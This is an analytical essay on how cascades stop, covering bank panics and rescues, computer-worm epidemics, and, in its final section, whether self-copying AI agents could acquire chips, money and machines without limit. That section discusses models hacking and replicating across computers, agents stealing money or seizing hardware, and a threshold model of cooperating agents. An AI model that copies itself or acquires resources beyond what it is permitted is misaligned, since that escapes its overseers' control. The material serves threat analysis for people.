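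Bernanke argued in 1990 that the loans must have looked unprofitable to the banks, since "otherwise, Fed persuasion would not have been needed" (quoted in Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*). That doesn't quite follow, because the banks might have lent without persuasion, and the Securities and Exchange Commission found that they generally kept to their existing lending procedures. But if even a few had refused for a day, some brokers would have defaulted for lack of cash. The Fed's own holdings did not grow unusually fast, which fits Bagehot's claim that early help is cheap.

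Some regulators doubted that there had been a cascade. The acting chairman of the CFTC, the futures regulator, said the trading patterns in its data did not match the supposed spiral between insurers and the traders who linked the two markets.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management was an American hedge fund that bet that price gaps between similar bonds would close. It began 1998 with about $25 of assets for every dollar of its own money. After Russia defaulted that August, investors rushed into the safest bonds and the gaps widened. By 22 September the fund had about $600 million of its own money left and still held more than $100 billion of assets.

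At its old leverage, the fund's remaining $600 million of capital would support only $15 billion of assets, so it would have had to sell about $85 billion. On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gathered the heads of the largest banks and securities firms at its offices, and 14 of the firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. This raised its capital to roughly $4.2 billion, enough to support $105 billion of assets, so it no longer had to sell quickly. The fund still held almost all its assets, and the new owners wound it down gradually and recovered their money.

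The Fed lent the fund nothing, so this was a deliberate private act, though the Fed had arranged the meeting. The fund itself estimated that a default could have cost its 17 largest counterparties $3–5 billion in all, about what the firms paid to prevent one. Each firm had a good reason to act but would have preferred the others to pay, and the Fed's invitation brought them together. Warren Buffett, with Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG, made another private offer that morning to buy the fund and add new capital, but it lapsed within an hour or so. The economist Kevin Dowd argued in 1999 that the Fed should have left the matter to such bidders.

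Markets remained strained after the deal. The Fed cut interest rates three times by mid-November, and conditions eased after the second cut, an unscheduled one on 15 October. The private money dealt with one fund's forced selling, but the central bank may well have been needed to stop the wider fall in confidence.

### September 2008

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day, a money market fund that had lent to Lehman could no longer repay its investors in full. Such funds buy short-term debt, and their investors expect to get back every dollar they put in. Within about a week, investors withdrew roughly $300 billion from funds that lent to banks and companies, about 15% of these funds' assets.

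On 19 September the Treasury announced a guarantee of money market funds, and withdrawals soon nearly stopped. Around 85% of the money was still in the funds and could have been withdrawn. The Treasury never paid a claim under the guarantee. This is the clearest modern case of a rescue stopping a large run, and it supports Bagehot's point that a believable promise may cost nothing.

But the guarantee covered only one part of the crisis. Congress authorised $700 billion for the financial system in October 2008, yet share prices kept falling until March 2009. In May, regulators estimated that the 19 largest banks could lose another $600 billion by the end of 2010 if the economy did worse than expected. Share prices had begun to rise while much of the possible loss was still ahead, and after so many official measures that nobody can credit the rise to any one of them.

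### What 2008 might have been

The best-known estimate of what would have happened without the measures comes from the economists Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, and Mark Zandi of the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics. In *The Financial Crisis*, Blinder and Zandi (2015) ran Moody's model of the American economy with and without the policies governments adopted. According to a Vox summary that hmelman (2015) reproduces, the run without those policies still included automatic stabilisers, such as food stamps and taxes that fall with income, and let the Fed cut interest rates to zero.

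| | Actual | Simulated without the special measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output | About 4% | Almost 14% |
| Length of the contraction | 18 months | More than three years |
| Jobs lost | About half the simulated number | More than 17 million |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | Almost 16% |

An earlier version of Blinder and Zandi's analysis put peak unemployment at 16.5%, according to Barr's *The silver lining in the high jobless rate* (2010). That version attributed a larger effect to the financial measures than to the fiscal stimulus.

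The economist John Taylor objected in 2010 that the exercise was not evidence about the policies, because it only showed what one model implied they would do. If the model's equations make rescues powerful, removing the rescues has to produce a deep slump. The objection applies to any simulation, but it is particularly serious here because post-war American data contain few panics from which to estimate how a banking collapse affects output. The direction of the result is credible, but the size of the gap, ten percentage points, is much less certain.

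In Blinder and Zandi's simulation, the slump ends even without a bank rescue. Their work therefore supports the claim that intervention made the crisis shorter and shallower, but not the stronger claim that only intervention could have ended it. The simulation still includes a good deal of state support, so it can't show how the crisis would have ended without any.

Others dispute what a rescue should be compared with. *Unintended Consequences, Part III* (2020) describes a scenario in which the large banks go through bankruptcy while ordinary fiscal stimulus supports the economy. Bank of America's shareholders would have lost everything, its bondholders would have become the owners, and its parts, including the broker Merrill Lynch, would have emerged free of debt. The banks' investors would bear the losses, as they should, but the weeks before the parts emerged would be dangerous. The run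 on money funds started a day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law stops most creditors from collecting, but it lets many short-term lenders and holders of derivatives seize collateral at once, and selling that collateral pushes prices down for everyone else.

### Panics before the Federal Reserve

The United States had no central bank between 1836 and 1914, so its panics in those years are the main evidence against the view. In an early count based on a financial newspaper, the economist Edwin Kemmerer found 8 major and 21 minor panics from 1873 to 1908. Jalil describes this count in an appendix to *A New History of Banking Panics in the United States, 1825-1929*. Kemmerer barely explained how he separated major panics from minor ones.

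The US banking panics before the Federal Reserve was founded all ended, and *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) examines how the severe ones did. Banks limited withdrawals and shared their risks through clearing-house loan certificates, as in 1907. The clearing houses stopped publishing figures for individual banks, so depositors could no longer pick out the weakest. Cheques that banks had certified then traded at a discount to cash, which measured how much people doubted the clearing house as a whole. Confidence had returned when the discount reached zero. Banks restricted payments for roughly six weeks in 1873, about a month in 1893 and about two months in 1907.

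The clearing houses also bailed out individual banks. The Cato Institute's *Fighting Financial Crises* counts 12 outright bank failures and five assisted banks in New York City between 1864 and 1913. In 1884 the clearing house rescued one of the five, Metropolitan National Bank, which was twice the size of the average member bank.

These panics show that banks can end a severe panic without a state rescue, but the panics did not end by themselves, because the banks intervened by suspending payments and sharing losses. Bernanke accepts this history. In a speech quoted in Bet On It's *How Banking Panics Worked Before the Fed*, he describes the larger banks taking the lead in deciding whether the banks under attack were sound.

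The economic damage is harder to establish. By the standard dating, the recessions around the panics of 1893 and 1907 lasted 17 and 13 months, compared with 18 months in 2007–09. The recession after the panic of 1873 lasted 65 months, though later work on industrial output suggests that the decline was over by 1875. On these dates, unaided panics did not always bring longer recessions. Hoon, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Financial Crises*, used state records from 1863 to 2022 and found that output was about 4% lower a year after a state's banks ran into trouble. The Fed existed for many of those years, so the figure does not cover unaided panics alone. Jalil points out that it is also hard to tell whether a panic caused a slump or the reverse.

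With the Fed in place, clearing houses in the early 1930s mostly left panics to it, but it often did not lend. Surviving banks cut their lending when depositors withdrew money. In *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, Mitchener and Richardson estimate that these cuts account for about a third of the fall in bank lending from 1929 to 1932, more than twice the effect of bank failures. Having a lender of last resort may be worse than having none if it displaces private arrangements and then does not lend.

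### Why rescued and unrescued crises are hard to compare

Governments intervene in the crises they fear most, so comparing average losses with and without a rescue is misleading. Suppose there are 100 crises. Left alone, 80 would each cost 1% of a year's output and 20 would each cost 10%. If governments intervene only in the 20 large ones, and a rescue halves the loss, the average loss will be 5% with a rescue and 1% without. Rescues will look harmful even though they reduced the damage.

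The claim that large crises end only with help has the same problem. If governments step in during all 20 large crises, every one will end after a rescue, even if rescues have no effect. We also can't infer much about the large crises from the 80 small ones that ended unaided. The small ones may have ended because few institutions had borrowed heavily or because the initial loss was minor, and neither would be true of a large crisis.

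A better comparison needs places in similar trouble, where something unrelated to the trouble determined who got help. Gary Richardson and William Troost found one in Mississippi, where the border between two Federal Reserve districts ran across the middle of the state. When panic spread there late in 1930, the Atlanta Fed lent freely to banks in the south, while the St Louis Fed, which covered the north, held back. Between July 1930 and July 1931, the number of banks fell by about 10% in the south, from 135 to 121, and by 20% in the north, from 165 to 132.

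Lending roughly halved the losses, which is good evidence that a lender of last resort works. But four-fifths of the northern banks were still open, so the panic there also stopped before most banks had closed. Help for the south may have protected the north too, in which case the comparison understates the effect of lending.

No such border exists for a nationwide rescue. Hoon and colleagues also compared states within the same year, which cancels out anything that affected every state equally, and still found output about 2.4% lower in the states with troubled banks. Because this also cancels out the effect of a nationwide guarantee, it cannot measure what the guarantee achieved. The closest equivalent would be a comparison of several countries that suffered the same shock, where law or politics, rather than the depth of the crisis, decided which ones could rescue their banks. That comparison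 is difficult for 2008 because the Fed's dollar loans to other central banks helped countries whose own governments did little.

### What expected rescues do to leverage

The oldest objection to Bagehot came from Thomson Hankey, a director of the Bank of England. Hankey rejected the idea that the Bank should keep money ready for bankers who had tied up their own, calling it the "most mischievous doctrine ever broached" in English banking. Economists now call the problem moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Bagehot replied that the banks already relied on the Bank of England and that no other store of idle cash existed. This was true, but it did not answer the objection that promising help would make the banks rely on it more.

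If lenders expect a rescue, they will accept higher leverage, which strengthens the selling loop described in the earlier discussion of forced sales. With assets of 100 and a price impact of 0.05% per unit sold, raising leverage from 10 to 15 increases the loop's multiplier from 0.45 to 0.70. An initial price fall of 1% can then grow to 3.3% instead of 1.8%. Each rescue could therefore make the next crisis larger, and the record would show growing crises that seemed to need larger rescues. Many who hold this view argue that the Fed's support for the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008 encouraged creditors to expect the same for Lehman, which made its bankruptcy in September a greater shock.

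Gary Gorton and Ellis Tallman answer that New York's clearing house was already bailing out large banks before the Fed existed. They conclude that crises arise because short-term debt is vulnerable to runs, not because people expect bailouts. The history shows that panics can happen without a public safety net, but it doesn't show that a public safety net leaves leverage unchanged. Clearing-house members paid for rescues themselves, so they had reason to watch each other's risks, and taxpayers are much less able to do that.

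The London panic of 1866 suggests a partial solution. During the panic of 1857, the Bank of England had lent heavily to bill brokers, who dealt in merchants' debts, and it then told them not to expect such help again. When the largest broker, Overend, Gurney, ran into trouble nine years later, the Bank let it fail and lent to almost everyone else with good security. This punished the reckless firm and ended the panic, but the firm's failure had set it off.

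## How self-copying computer worms stopped spreading

The Bank of England could end a panic by changing what lenders expected, but a computer worm's spread doesn't depend on lenders' expectations. A worm runs on each new machine without anyone starting it. It needs machines with an unrepaired flaw, but copying uses almost none of its own resources, because each infected machine supplies the computing power and the connection for the next attack. Unlike a fund in the selling loop, which shrinks with every sale, a worm gains capacity with every machine it takes over. Worms are therefore the closest historical case to AI agents that copy themselves, and all the famous ones stopped growing.

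### The random-scanning model

Many worms look for victims by trying internet addresses at random. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described this kind of spread with one equation. Let a be the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K the number of vulnerable machines that one copy finds and infects per hour at the start. Later, a fraction a of the vulnerable machines a copy finds already have the worm, so it adds only K·(1 − a) new ones per hour. Multiplying by the fraction already infected gives the speed of growth:

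da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

While a is small, the worm grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/K hours. Staniford and his co-authors fitted K = 1.8 to the Code Red outbreak of 19 July 2001, so the worm doubled about every 23 minutes at first. With that K, a worm takes 2.6 hours to spread from 1% of its targets to half of them, and another 2.6 hours to reach 99%. By then, each copy finds a new victim about once every two days, compared with 1.8 an hour at the start.

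For a worm that scans the whole internet evenly, K is the number of addresses each copy tries per hour multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. If owners repair half of those machines, K halves.

The model leaves out repair, so the infected fraction rises to 100% and stays there, whereas an epidemic from which people recover leaves some people uninfected. The model therefore explains why a worm stops growing, but not what removes it.

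### Code Red, Slammer and Witty

The first version of Code Red appeared around 12 July 2001 and spread slowly. Because of a mistake in how it generated random numbers, every copy worked through the same lists of addresses and kept trying machines that earlier copies had already attacked. A corrected version began spreading on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002, *Code-Red*).

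Code Red was also programmed to stop looking for victims from the 20th of each month, by the infected machine's own clock, and attack the White House website instead. Most machines stopped scanning around midnight UTC on 19 July, but by then the worm had few machines left to infect. Staniford and colleagues found that the number of copies had stopped rising a few hours earlier. Moore and colleagues think the worm would have infected more machines without the cutoff, though at a falling rate. The cutoff therefore probably prevented only a small part of the infections.

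Machines with wrong clocks kept the worm alive, and on 1 August it began spreading again, this time with K at about 0.7. Since the code was the same, Staniford and his co-authors inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in 11 days. Moore and his co-authors contacted 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day, and only about 32% of those that answered had the repair before the worm returned. The two findings may be compatible, because many machines did not answer, perhaps because their owners had shielded them or turned off the vulnerable software. The repaired share then rose to 64%, which suggests that many owners acted only after the worm came back.

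Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of copies doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Each copy fitted in a single small packet and did not have to wait for a reply, so only the connection limited its speed. The formula for K gives a similar result. Copies sent about 4,000 packets a second on average and had at least 75,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses. At that rate, each copy finds a victim every 14 seconds, and the number of copies doubles about every 10 seconds. The formula is only a rough guide. For Code Red, it gives 3.3 victims an hour, nearly twice the fitted figure.

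After about three minutes, Slammer was sending 55 million packets a second and had saturated many network links. New copies had to share those links with older ones, so each added less traffic than the one before. The worm then spread more slowly than the model predicted, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Saturated links slowed the last phase of the spread, which ended because the worm ran short of targets.

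Slammer's author also made mistakes in generating random numbers, so each copy could reach only part of the internet. But the copies started from different values and together covered all of it, so a fault much like the one that crippled the first version of Code Red hardly mattered.

Delay limits a cascade only if something removes infected machines in the meantime. Network administrators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved their networks, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) judged in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it did nothing to limit the spread. The repair had been available for six months, but nobody could have applied it to thousands of machines in a few minutes.

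The Witty worm, which began spreading on 19 March 2004, attacked only machines running one company's security software. Shannon and Moore (2004) estimate in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* that it infected at most 12,000 machines. It infected 110 in the first ten seconds, far too many for random scanning, so someone had prepared the starting points. After about 45 minutes, it had infected most of the vulnerable machines.

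After every 20,000 packets it sent, a copy of the Witty worm overwrote a random part of its host's disk, so the machine would eventually crash. Half of the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours, which Shannon and Moore attribute mainly to the crashes and partly to filtering and repairs. An analysis quoted in eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* predicted that the worm would disappear along with all the affected systems.

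The damage came too late to protect most targets. An infected machine sent an average of 357 packets a second, so it overwrote 65 kilobytes roughly once a minute. In the 45 minutes before the peak, it would have overwritten about 3 megabytes of a disk that probably held many gigabytes. Most machines would have lasted long enough to pass the worm on, although some failed sooner. The security company F-Secure thought the count of 12,000 infected machines was too low because many corrupted themselves almost instantly, before anyone could observe them. In those cases the damage may well have prevented further infections.

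Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) explains that the Witty worm's random-number generator could never produce about 10% of internet addresses, so random scanning could not reach vulnerable machines at those addresses.

### Morris and WannaCry

The internet had just over 60,000 computers when Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. The worm could infect only two families of machine. Morris designed it to skip machines that already had a copy, but he feared that administrators would make their machines report a copy falsely. He therefore had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh such report, according to the court documents described in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*. This meant that copies could build up on a single machine.

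Spafford (1991) recounts in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the surplus copies overloaded the machines, and some stopped working altogether. The overload must have slowed the spread from those machines, but it also alerted their users. By 5 a.m. the next day, less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery, programmers at Berkeley had published interim steps to halt it. A team at Purdue published a simpler method that evening.

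The US government's audit office (GAO, 1989) reported that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers and that most sites were clear of it after two days, largely thanks to university experts. Nobody knows how many machines were vulnerable, so it is unclear whether the worm was running out of targets by then. But people clearly removed it, and they might have taken longer to notice a worm without the seventh-copy rule.

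Separation had a drawback here too. Some sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which cut them off from the people working on a fix. Spafford notes that this slowed the distribution of the instructions for stopping the worm.

WannaCry is the clearest example of a worm that stopped spreading while vulnerable machines remained. It began spreading on 12 May 2017, encrypting files and demanding payment, and by most estimates infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Each new copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address and shut down if it received a response.

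A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed the address in the code that afternoon and found that nobody owned it. He registered it for about $10 to track the infections, and only later learned that he had stopped most of the spread. He suspected that the worm's creators had meant the check to detect researchers' test systems, some of which respond to requests for any address, but nobody has confirmed this.

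The registration kept new copies from becoming active wherever they could reach the address. It did not repair machines or decrypt files, and copies on networks that blocked the connection kept running. In late June, another destructive program, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw, so many machines must still have been vulnerable. Modified versions of WannaCry without a working check also circulated, and one halted production at factories of the chipmaker TSMC in August 2018.

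WannaCry stopped only because the program had a weakness and someone happened to use it. Nobody had installed the worm's check of a web address to protect the network, as engineers install a relay. If a cautious analyst had watched the address without registering it, the worm would have kept running.

### The threshold for dying out

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM asked how fast people must remove a computer virus for it to disappear. In their model, owners clean infected machines at a certain rate but leave them open to reinfection. For a worm that scans at random, this adds a loss term to the growth equation, with γ as the rate at which owners clean each machine:

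da/dt = K·a·(1 − a) − γ·a

The worm's initial reproduction number is K/γ, the infection rate divided by the cleaning rate. If γ is larger than K, the worm dies out. If K is larger, the infected fraction a grows until it levels off at 1 − γ/K, where new infections and cleaning balance.

Kephart and White concluded that a defence doesn't have to be perfect as long as cleaning outpaces infection. Cleaning that quickly was realistic for the viruses of 1991, many of which travelled on floppy disks, but not for fast worms. To keep K/γ below 1, owners would have had to clean each machine in under 33 minutes on average for Code Red and under 12 seconds for Slammer.

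Restarting a machine infected with Code Red erased the worm but left the flaw, so the machine could be infected again. If every machine had restarted once a day, γ would have been 1/24 per hour, and with K at 1.8 the worm would have levelled off at about 98% of vulnerable machines. For the worm to die out at that restart rate, repairs would have had to bring K below 0.042, which means fixing almost 98% of the machines. The August 2001 survey found that 64% had been fixed. Staniford and colleagues reported that Code Red returned every month and grew stronger each time, for reasons they could not identify.

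### Conficker

Conficker began to spread in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. Early in 2009, a group of companies and researchers took over the internet addresses the worm used to contact its makers, so that infected machines instead contacted a system run by the defenders, called a sinkhole. The makers eventually gave up on the worm.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found from the sinkhole's records, in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, that nearly a million machines still had the worm six years later. The number of infected machines fell slowly. They calculated a typical rate of decline for each country, and the median was 37% a year. At that rate, half of the originally infected machines are clean after about 18 months, and about 6% still have the worm after six years.

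Conficker stopped growing once it had infected most of the machines it could reach and owners had repaired many of the rest. It survived because the owners of the remaining infected machines had little reason to act. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have thought the neutralised worm was too small a threat to justify a cleanup. They also suggest that some of the decline in infections may have come from people buying new computers or upgrading old ones. National cleanup campaigns had no visible effect.

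A graph of Conficker's growth up to 2010 would have looked much like one for a worm about to vanish, but Conficker persisted. This mattered because infected machines were also more exposed to other attacks. Asghari and his co-authors found that some also had GameoverZeus, a program criminals used to steal banking details.

Conficker never reached a flat plateau, because its numbers kept falling. But they took 18 months to halve, so for the people at risk the cascade had not ended. Code Red's monthly return was closer to a true plateau, because reinfection replaced the copies that restarts had removed.

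### Networks with very large hubs

Kephart and White's threshold does not easily explain why many computer viruses survived for months or years while infecting only a small fraction of machines. By the formula above, a virus that settles on 1% of machines must spread 1.01 times as fast as people remove it. If it spread 2% more slowly, it would disappear, and if it spread 2% faster, it would settle on about 3%. It would be strange for many different viruses to all be that close to the threshold.

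In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani offered an explanation. They studied programs that spread along links between particular machines or people, such as e-mail contacts, where a few hubs have vastly more links than the rest. Let λ be the rate at which an infected machine infects a given neighbour, divided by the rate at which owners clean it. An infection persists if λ is above

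λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per machine and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. The square appears because a hub with many links is both more likely to catch the infection and able to pass it to more neighbours.

Suppose 990 machines have 4 links each and 10 hubs have 200 each. The average number of links, ⟨k⟩, is about 6, and the average of its square, ⟨k²⟩, is about 416. The epidemic threshold λc is ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, or 0.014. If every machine had 6 links, λc would be 0.167, almost 12 times as high. The ten hubs account for most of the difference. In some networks with no upper limit on the size of the hubs, ⟨k²⟩ grows without bound as the network grows, and λc falls to zero. Then even a very weak infection can persist at a very low level, without its spreading rate having to fall just above a threshold by coincidence.

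Real networks are finite, however, and Robert May and Alun Lloyd pointed out in 2001 that a finite network always has a threshold. In the model that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used, the threshold λc is about 1/(m·ln(kmax/m)), where m is the smallest number of links a node has and kmax is the largest. With m = 3, the threshold is 0.048 if the largest hub has 3,000 links and 0.024 if it has 3 million. The threshold falls slowly as hubs grow, but in large networks it may still be too low to stop much in practice.

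The objection makes the theory less dramatic but doesn't change its practical advice. Protecting the ten hubs in the example would leave machines with at most four links each and raise the threshold to at least 0.25. Protecting ten random machines would barely change the threshold.

These results apply weakly to Code Red, Slammer and Witty, which could try any address directly and did not depend on a network of contacts. The equation with K is a better guide to their spread. Hubs matter mainly for programs that travel by e-mail or between trusted systems.

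### Accidents, physical limits and people

| Limit | Worm | Kind of limit | Effect on the number infected | Could a program that changed its method avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy tried the same addresses | Code Red, first version | Accident of design | Large | Yes |
| Repeated copies overloaded machines | Morris | Accident of design | Unknown, but it raised the alarm | Yes |
| Some addresses out of reach | Witty | Accident of design | About a tenth of addresses | Yes |
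| Check of an unregistered web address | WannaCry | Accident of design, which a person then used | Large | Yes |
| Date on which scanning stopped | Code Red | Deliberate design | Small | Yes |
| Damage to the host | Witty | Deliberate design | Probably small | Yes |
| Saturated network links | Slammer | Physical | Small, though it slowed the last phase | Partly, by sending less |
| Too few vulnerable machines left | Code Red, Slammer, Witty | Physical | Set the maximum | Only by finding another flaw |
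| Repair, filtering and cleaning | All | Human | Small for fast worms, large for Morris | Partly, by hiding |

The two limits that clearly stopped a worm while most of its potential victims remained were both accidents of design, and neither lasted. Code Red's lists of addresses limited its spread for a week, until someone changed the random numbers. WannaCry's web address worked for longer, but modified versions that ignored it soon appeared. In both cases a person had to change the program, because none of these worms could find its own mistakes.

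Some of the other limits came from scanning as fast as possible. Slammer filled the links it depended on and made itself obvious, which let administrators block it within an hour. Moore and colleagues noted that a subtler worm could have stopped scanning once it had infected all its targets and stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines. Just identifying the attack would then have taken hours or days, and people might never have found many of the infected machines. Witty's author also chose to make it damage its hosts, and a worm that left them alone would probably have lasted longer.

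The shortage of targets is much harder to avoid. Nimda, a worm of September 2001, spread in at least five ways, and Staniford and colleagues describe it as persisting on the internet for months. One of its methods used openings left by an earlier worm, so one cascade had helped another spread. But each method reaches a finite group of vulnerable machines, so using several gives a worm more targets but still a limited number. To avoid running out, a program would have to find new flaws faster than owners repaired the old ones.

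That happened to some extent with botnets, networks of infected machines that a person controls remotely. Shannon and Moore warned in 2004 that these were a greater threat than worms because an operator could change what the programs did after they had spread. The takeover of Conficker's addresses left the worm on millions of machines but made it much harder for its makers to send new instructions. Such a takeover works against programs that get their improvements from outside, and would be less effective against one that could devise its own.

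## Would AI agents that acquire resources or copy themselves run out of them?

Worms, forced selling and blackouts mostly used up resources they could not replace. An AI agent may be able to replace what it uses by earning or stealing money, renting or seizing computers, and recruiting other agents, and each gain would make the next one easier. People disagree about whether such agents would still reach a limit, and whether that limit would end the cascade or only cap its size.

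Part of the disagreement is over whether to count all the world's computers or only those that agents can reach. When an agent takes over a computer, agents control a larger share of the world's computers, but the total stays the same. Unlike a worm, an agent can reach more machines by finding another flaw or earning enough to rent one legally. Agents are therefore limited by the number of machines they can reach, which can change during the cascade.

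### Chips, money and permission

Capable agents need specialised chips, which cost money. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could copy themselves from one computer to another in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The smaller ones ran on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1–2 an hour, and the largest needed two better chips, at $5–8 an hour. At the lower price, 10,000 agents with a chip each would cost about $88–175 million a year. Several agents can share a chip, so the actual cost might be lower.

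The supply of chips grows quickly for an industrial product, but more slowly than software can spread. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year, or doubling every ten months. In one demonstration by Air and colleagues, an agent set off a chain of three copies, each on a new machine, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If every copy kept producing another at that pace, one agent would have a million descendants in about 18 hours. Nothing close to this is possible today, because most attempts in their tests failed and suitable machines are rare. But if agents did multiply that fast, the world's stock of chips would barely grow in the meantime.

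Electricity and chip production also limit the number of agents in the longer run. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* summarises a report by more than 100 experts, which lists energy constraints and bottlenecks in chip production among the things that could slow AI progress by 2030. The forecast is about AI capabilities, but a growing number of agents would also need chips and electricity.

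Agents working for a company face a tighter limit, because the company sets a budget for each run and decides which accounts the agents may use. A run stops when it has spent its budget, even if nobody is watching. But the budget covers only what the company provides. An agent that rented its own chip at $1–2 an hour would need to bring in $24–48 a day to keep going. If agents could earn or steal that much reliably, money would not be much of a barrier, and the remaining barriers would be identity checks, payment systems and the supply of machines.

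The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it and because they move slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it, and favour controls on that power, such as restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs. In a follow-up the same year, they explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable.

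Their forecast mainly concerns agents that need someone's approval. Restricted permissions limit agents because companies maintain the restrictions, so the argument does not imply that unauthorised agents would run out of resources without anyone stopping them. Those agents would skip the slow process of winning an organisation's trust, but they would still have to get past the people and systems that guard its computers and money.

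### How cooperation creates a threshold

Crawley and Tanaka argue against relying on such limits. The unit in their model is an active AI system that can help add others. A stolen password or a copied file adds nothing to the count until it leads to another working agent, while recruiting an agent that is already running adds one unit.

Suppose first that the agents work separately. In each interval of length τ, every agent makes one attempt to add others, which succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents drop out over the same interval. The population N changes by an average of N·(κ·q − μ) per interval, so it grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. Gains and losses are both proportional to N, so the size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows.

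Now suppose that all N agents cooperate on one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N) and adds κ·N agents. The equation becomes

τ·dN/dt = N·[κ·p(N) − μ]

The critical success rate is still μ/κ, but whether the agents reach it now depends on the size of the population. An agent lasts 1/μ intervals on average and produces κ·p(N) new agents in each, so the reproduction number, R, is κ·p(N)/μ.

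To get p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching choices. They assume that searching one step deeper multiplies the work by a constant factor and also resolves a constant fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail. The failure rate therefore falls as a power of the work. If the agents divide the search without overlapping, the work is proportional to N, which gives

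p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)·(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate measured with N₀ agents, and β, the collaboration gain, expresses how much extra agents help. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the population threshold:

N* = N₀·[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the critical rate is 20% and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the population cuts the failure rate by only 2.4%, but the cuts compound. The threshold is 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents.

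| Cooperating agents | Chance that an attempt succeeds | R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 64 | 14% | 0.71 |
| 256 | 18% | 0.92 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 22% | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 |

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would see a population that tends to die out, and might wrongly conclude that 1,000 would be safe too. R rises with every agent added, whereas a worm's R falls as it spreads. Power grids can behave like the agents, but a grid has a fixed number of lines to lose.

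### How much weight the model can bear

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory. They chose the example's numbers for illustration, and they say the model doesn't show whether any current population is near a threshold. The evidence for the shape of p(N) is also thin. OpenAI has published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Fitting the formula to them gives values of β between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the example's other numbers unchanged, that range of β puts the threshold between about 88 and 1,780 agents. OpenAI has also run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, far more than the 16 agents in its largest published cyber test.

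Other evidence on the formula is indirect. One study found that success on software tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024, roughly as the formula predicts over a limited range. But there is also evidence that the effort of coordinating agents can limit or cancel the benefit of adding more. Crawley and Tanaka found that the amount of text groups of agents produced, an imperfect measure of their work, grew much more slowly than the number of agents. If useful work grows as N^0.72 instead of N, the threshold in the example rises from 463 to about 1,710.

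The equation also tracks the expected number of agents, which can differ greatly from the typical number when growth depends on one joint attempt in each interval. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, a success enlarges the population by 80% after losses, and a failure shrinks it by 20%. A population at the threshold of 463 agents would average two successes in ten intervals, which would leave it at about 54% of its original size (1.8² × 0.8⁸). The expected number holds steady only because rare runs of successes produce enormous populations. On these assumptions, a typical population starts to grow at around 7,800 agents. The difference between expected and typical growth is much smaller if κ and μ are both small, because each success or failure then changes the population less.

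Better models would lower the threshold much faster than extra agents raise the success rate. If the 16 agents in the example succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would drop from 463 to about 90. At 20% it would disappear, because even the small group would sustain itself. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want laboratories to re-estimate the threshold for each new model generation. They propose enlarging populations gradually in controlled environments, measuring how the agents' hacking ability changes with their number, and keeping deployed populations below the estimated threshold.

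### When resources run short

The equation keeps κ constant, so above the threshold the population grows without end. The case where resources become scarce is not part of Crawley and Tanaka's results, and what follows is an extension of their model with invented numbers. Let K be the largest number of agents that the machines, money and accounts within reach could support. (In the worm equation, K was an infection rate.) Replacing κ with κ·(1 − N/K) means that a success adds fewer agents as the population approaches K:

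τ·dN/dt = N·[κ·(1 − N/K)·p − μ]

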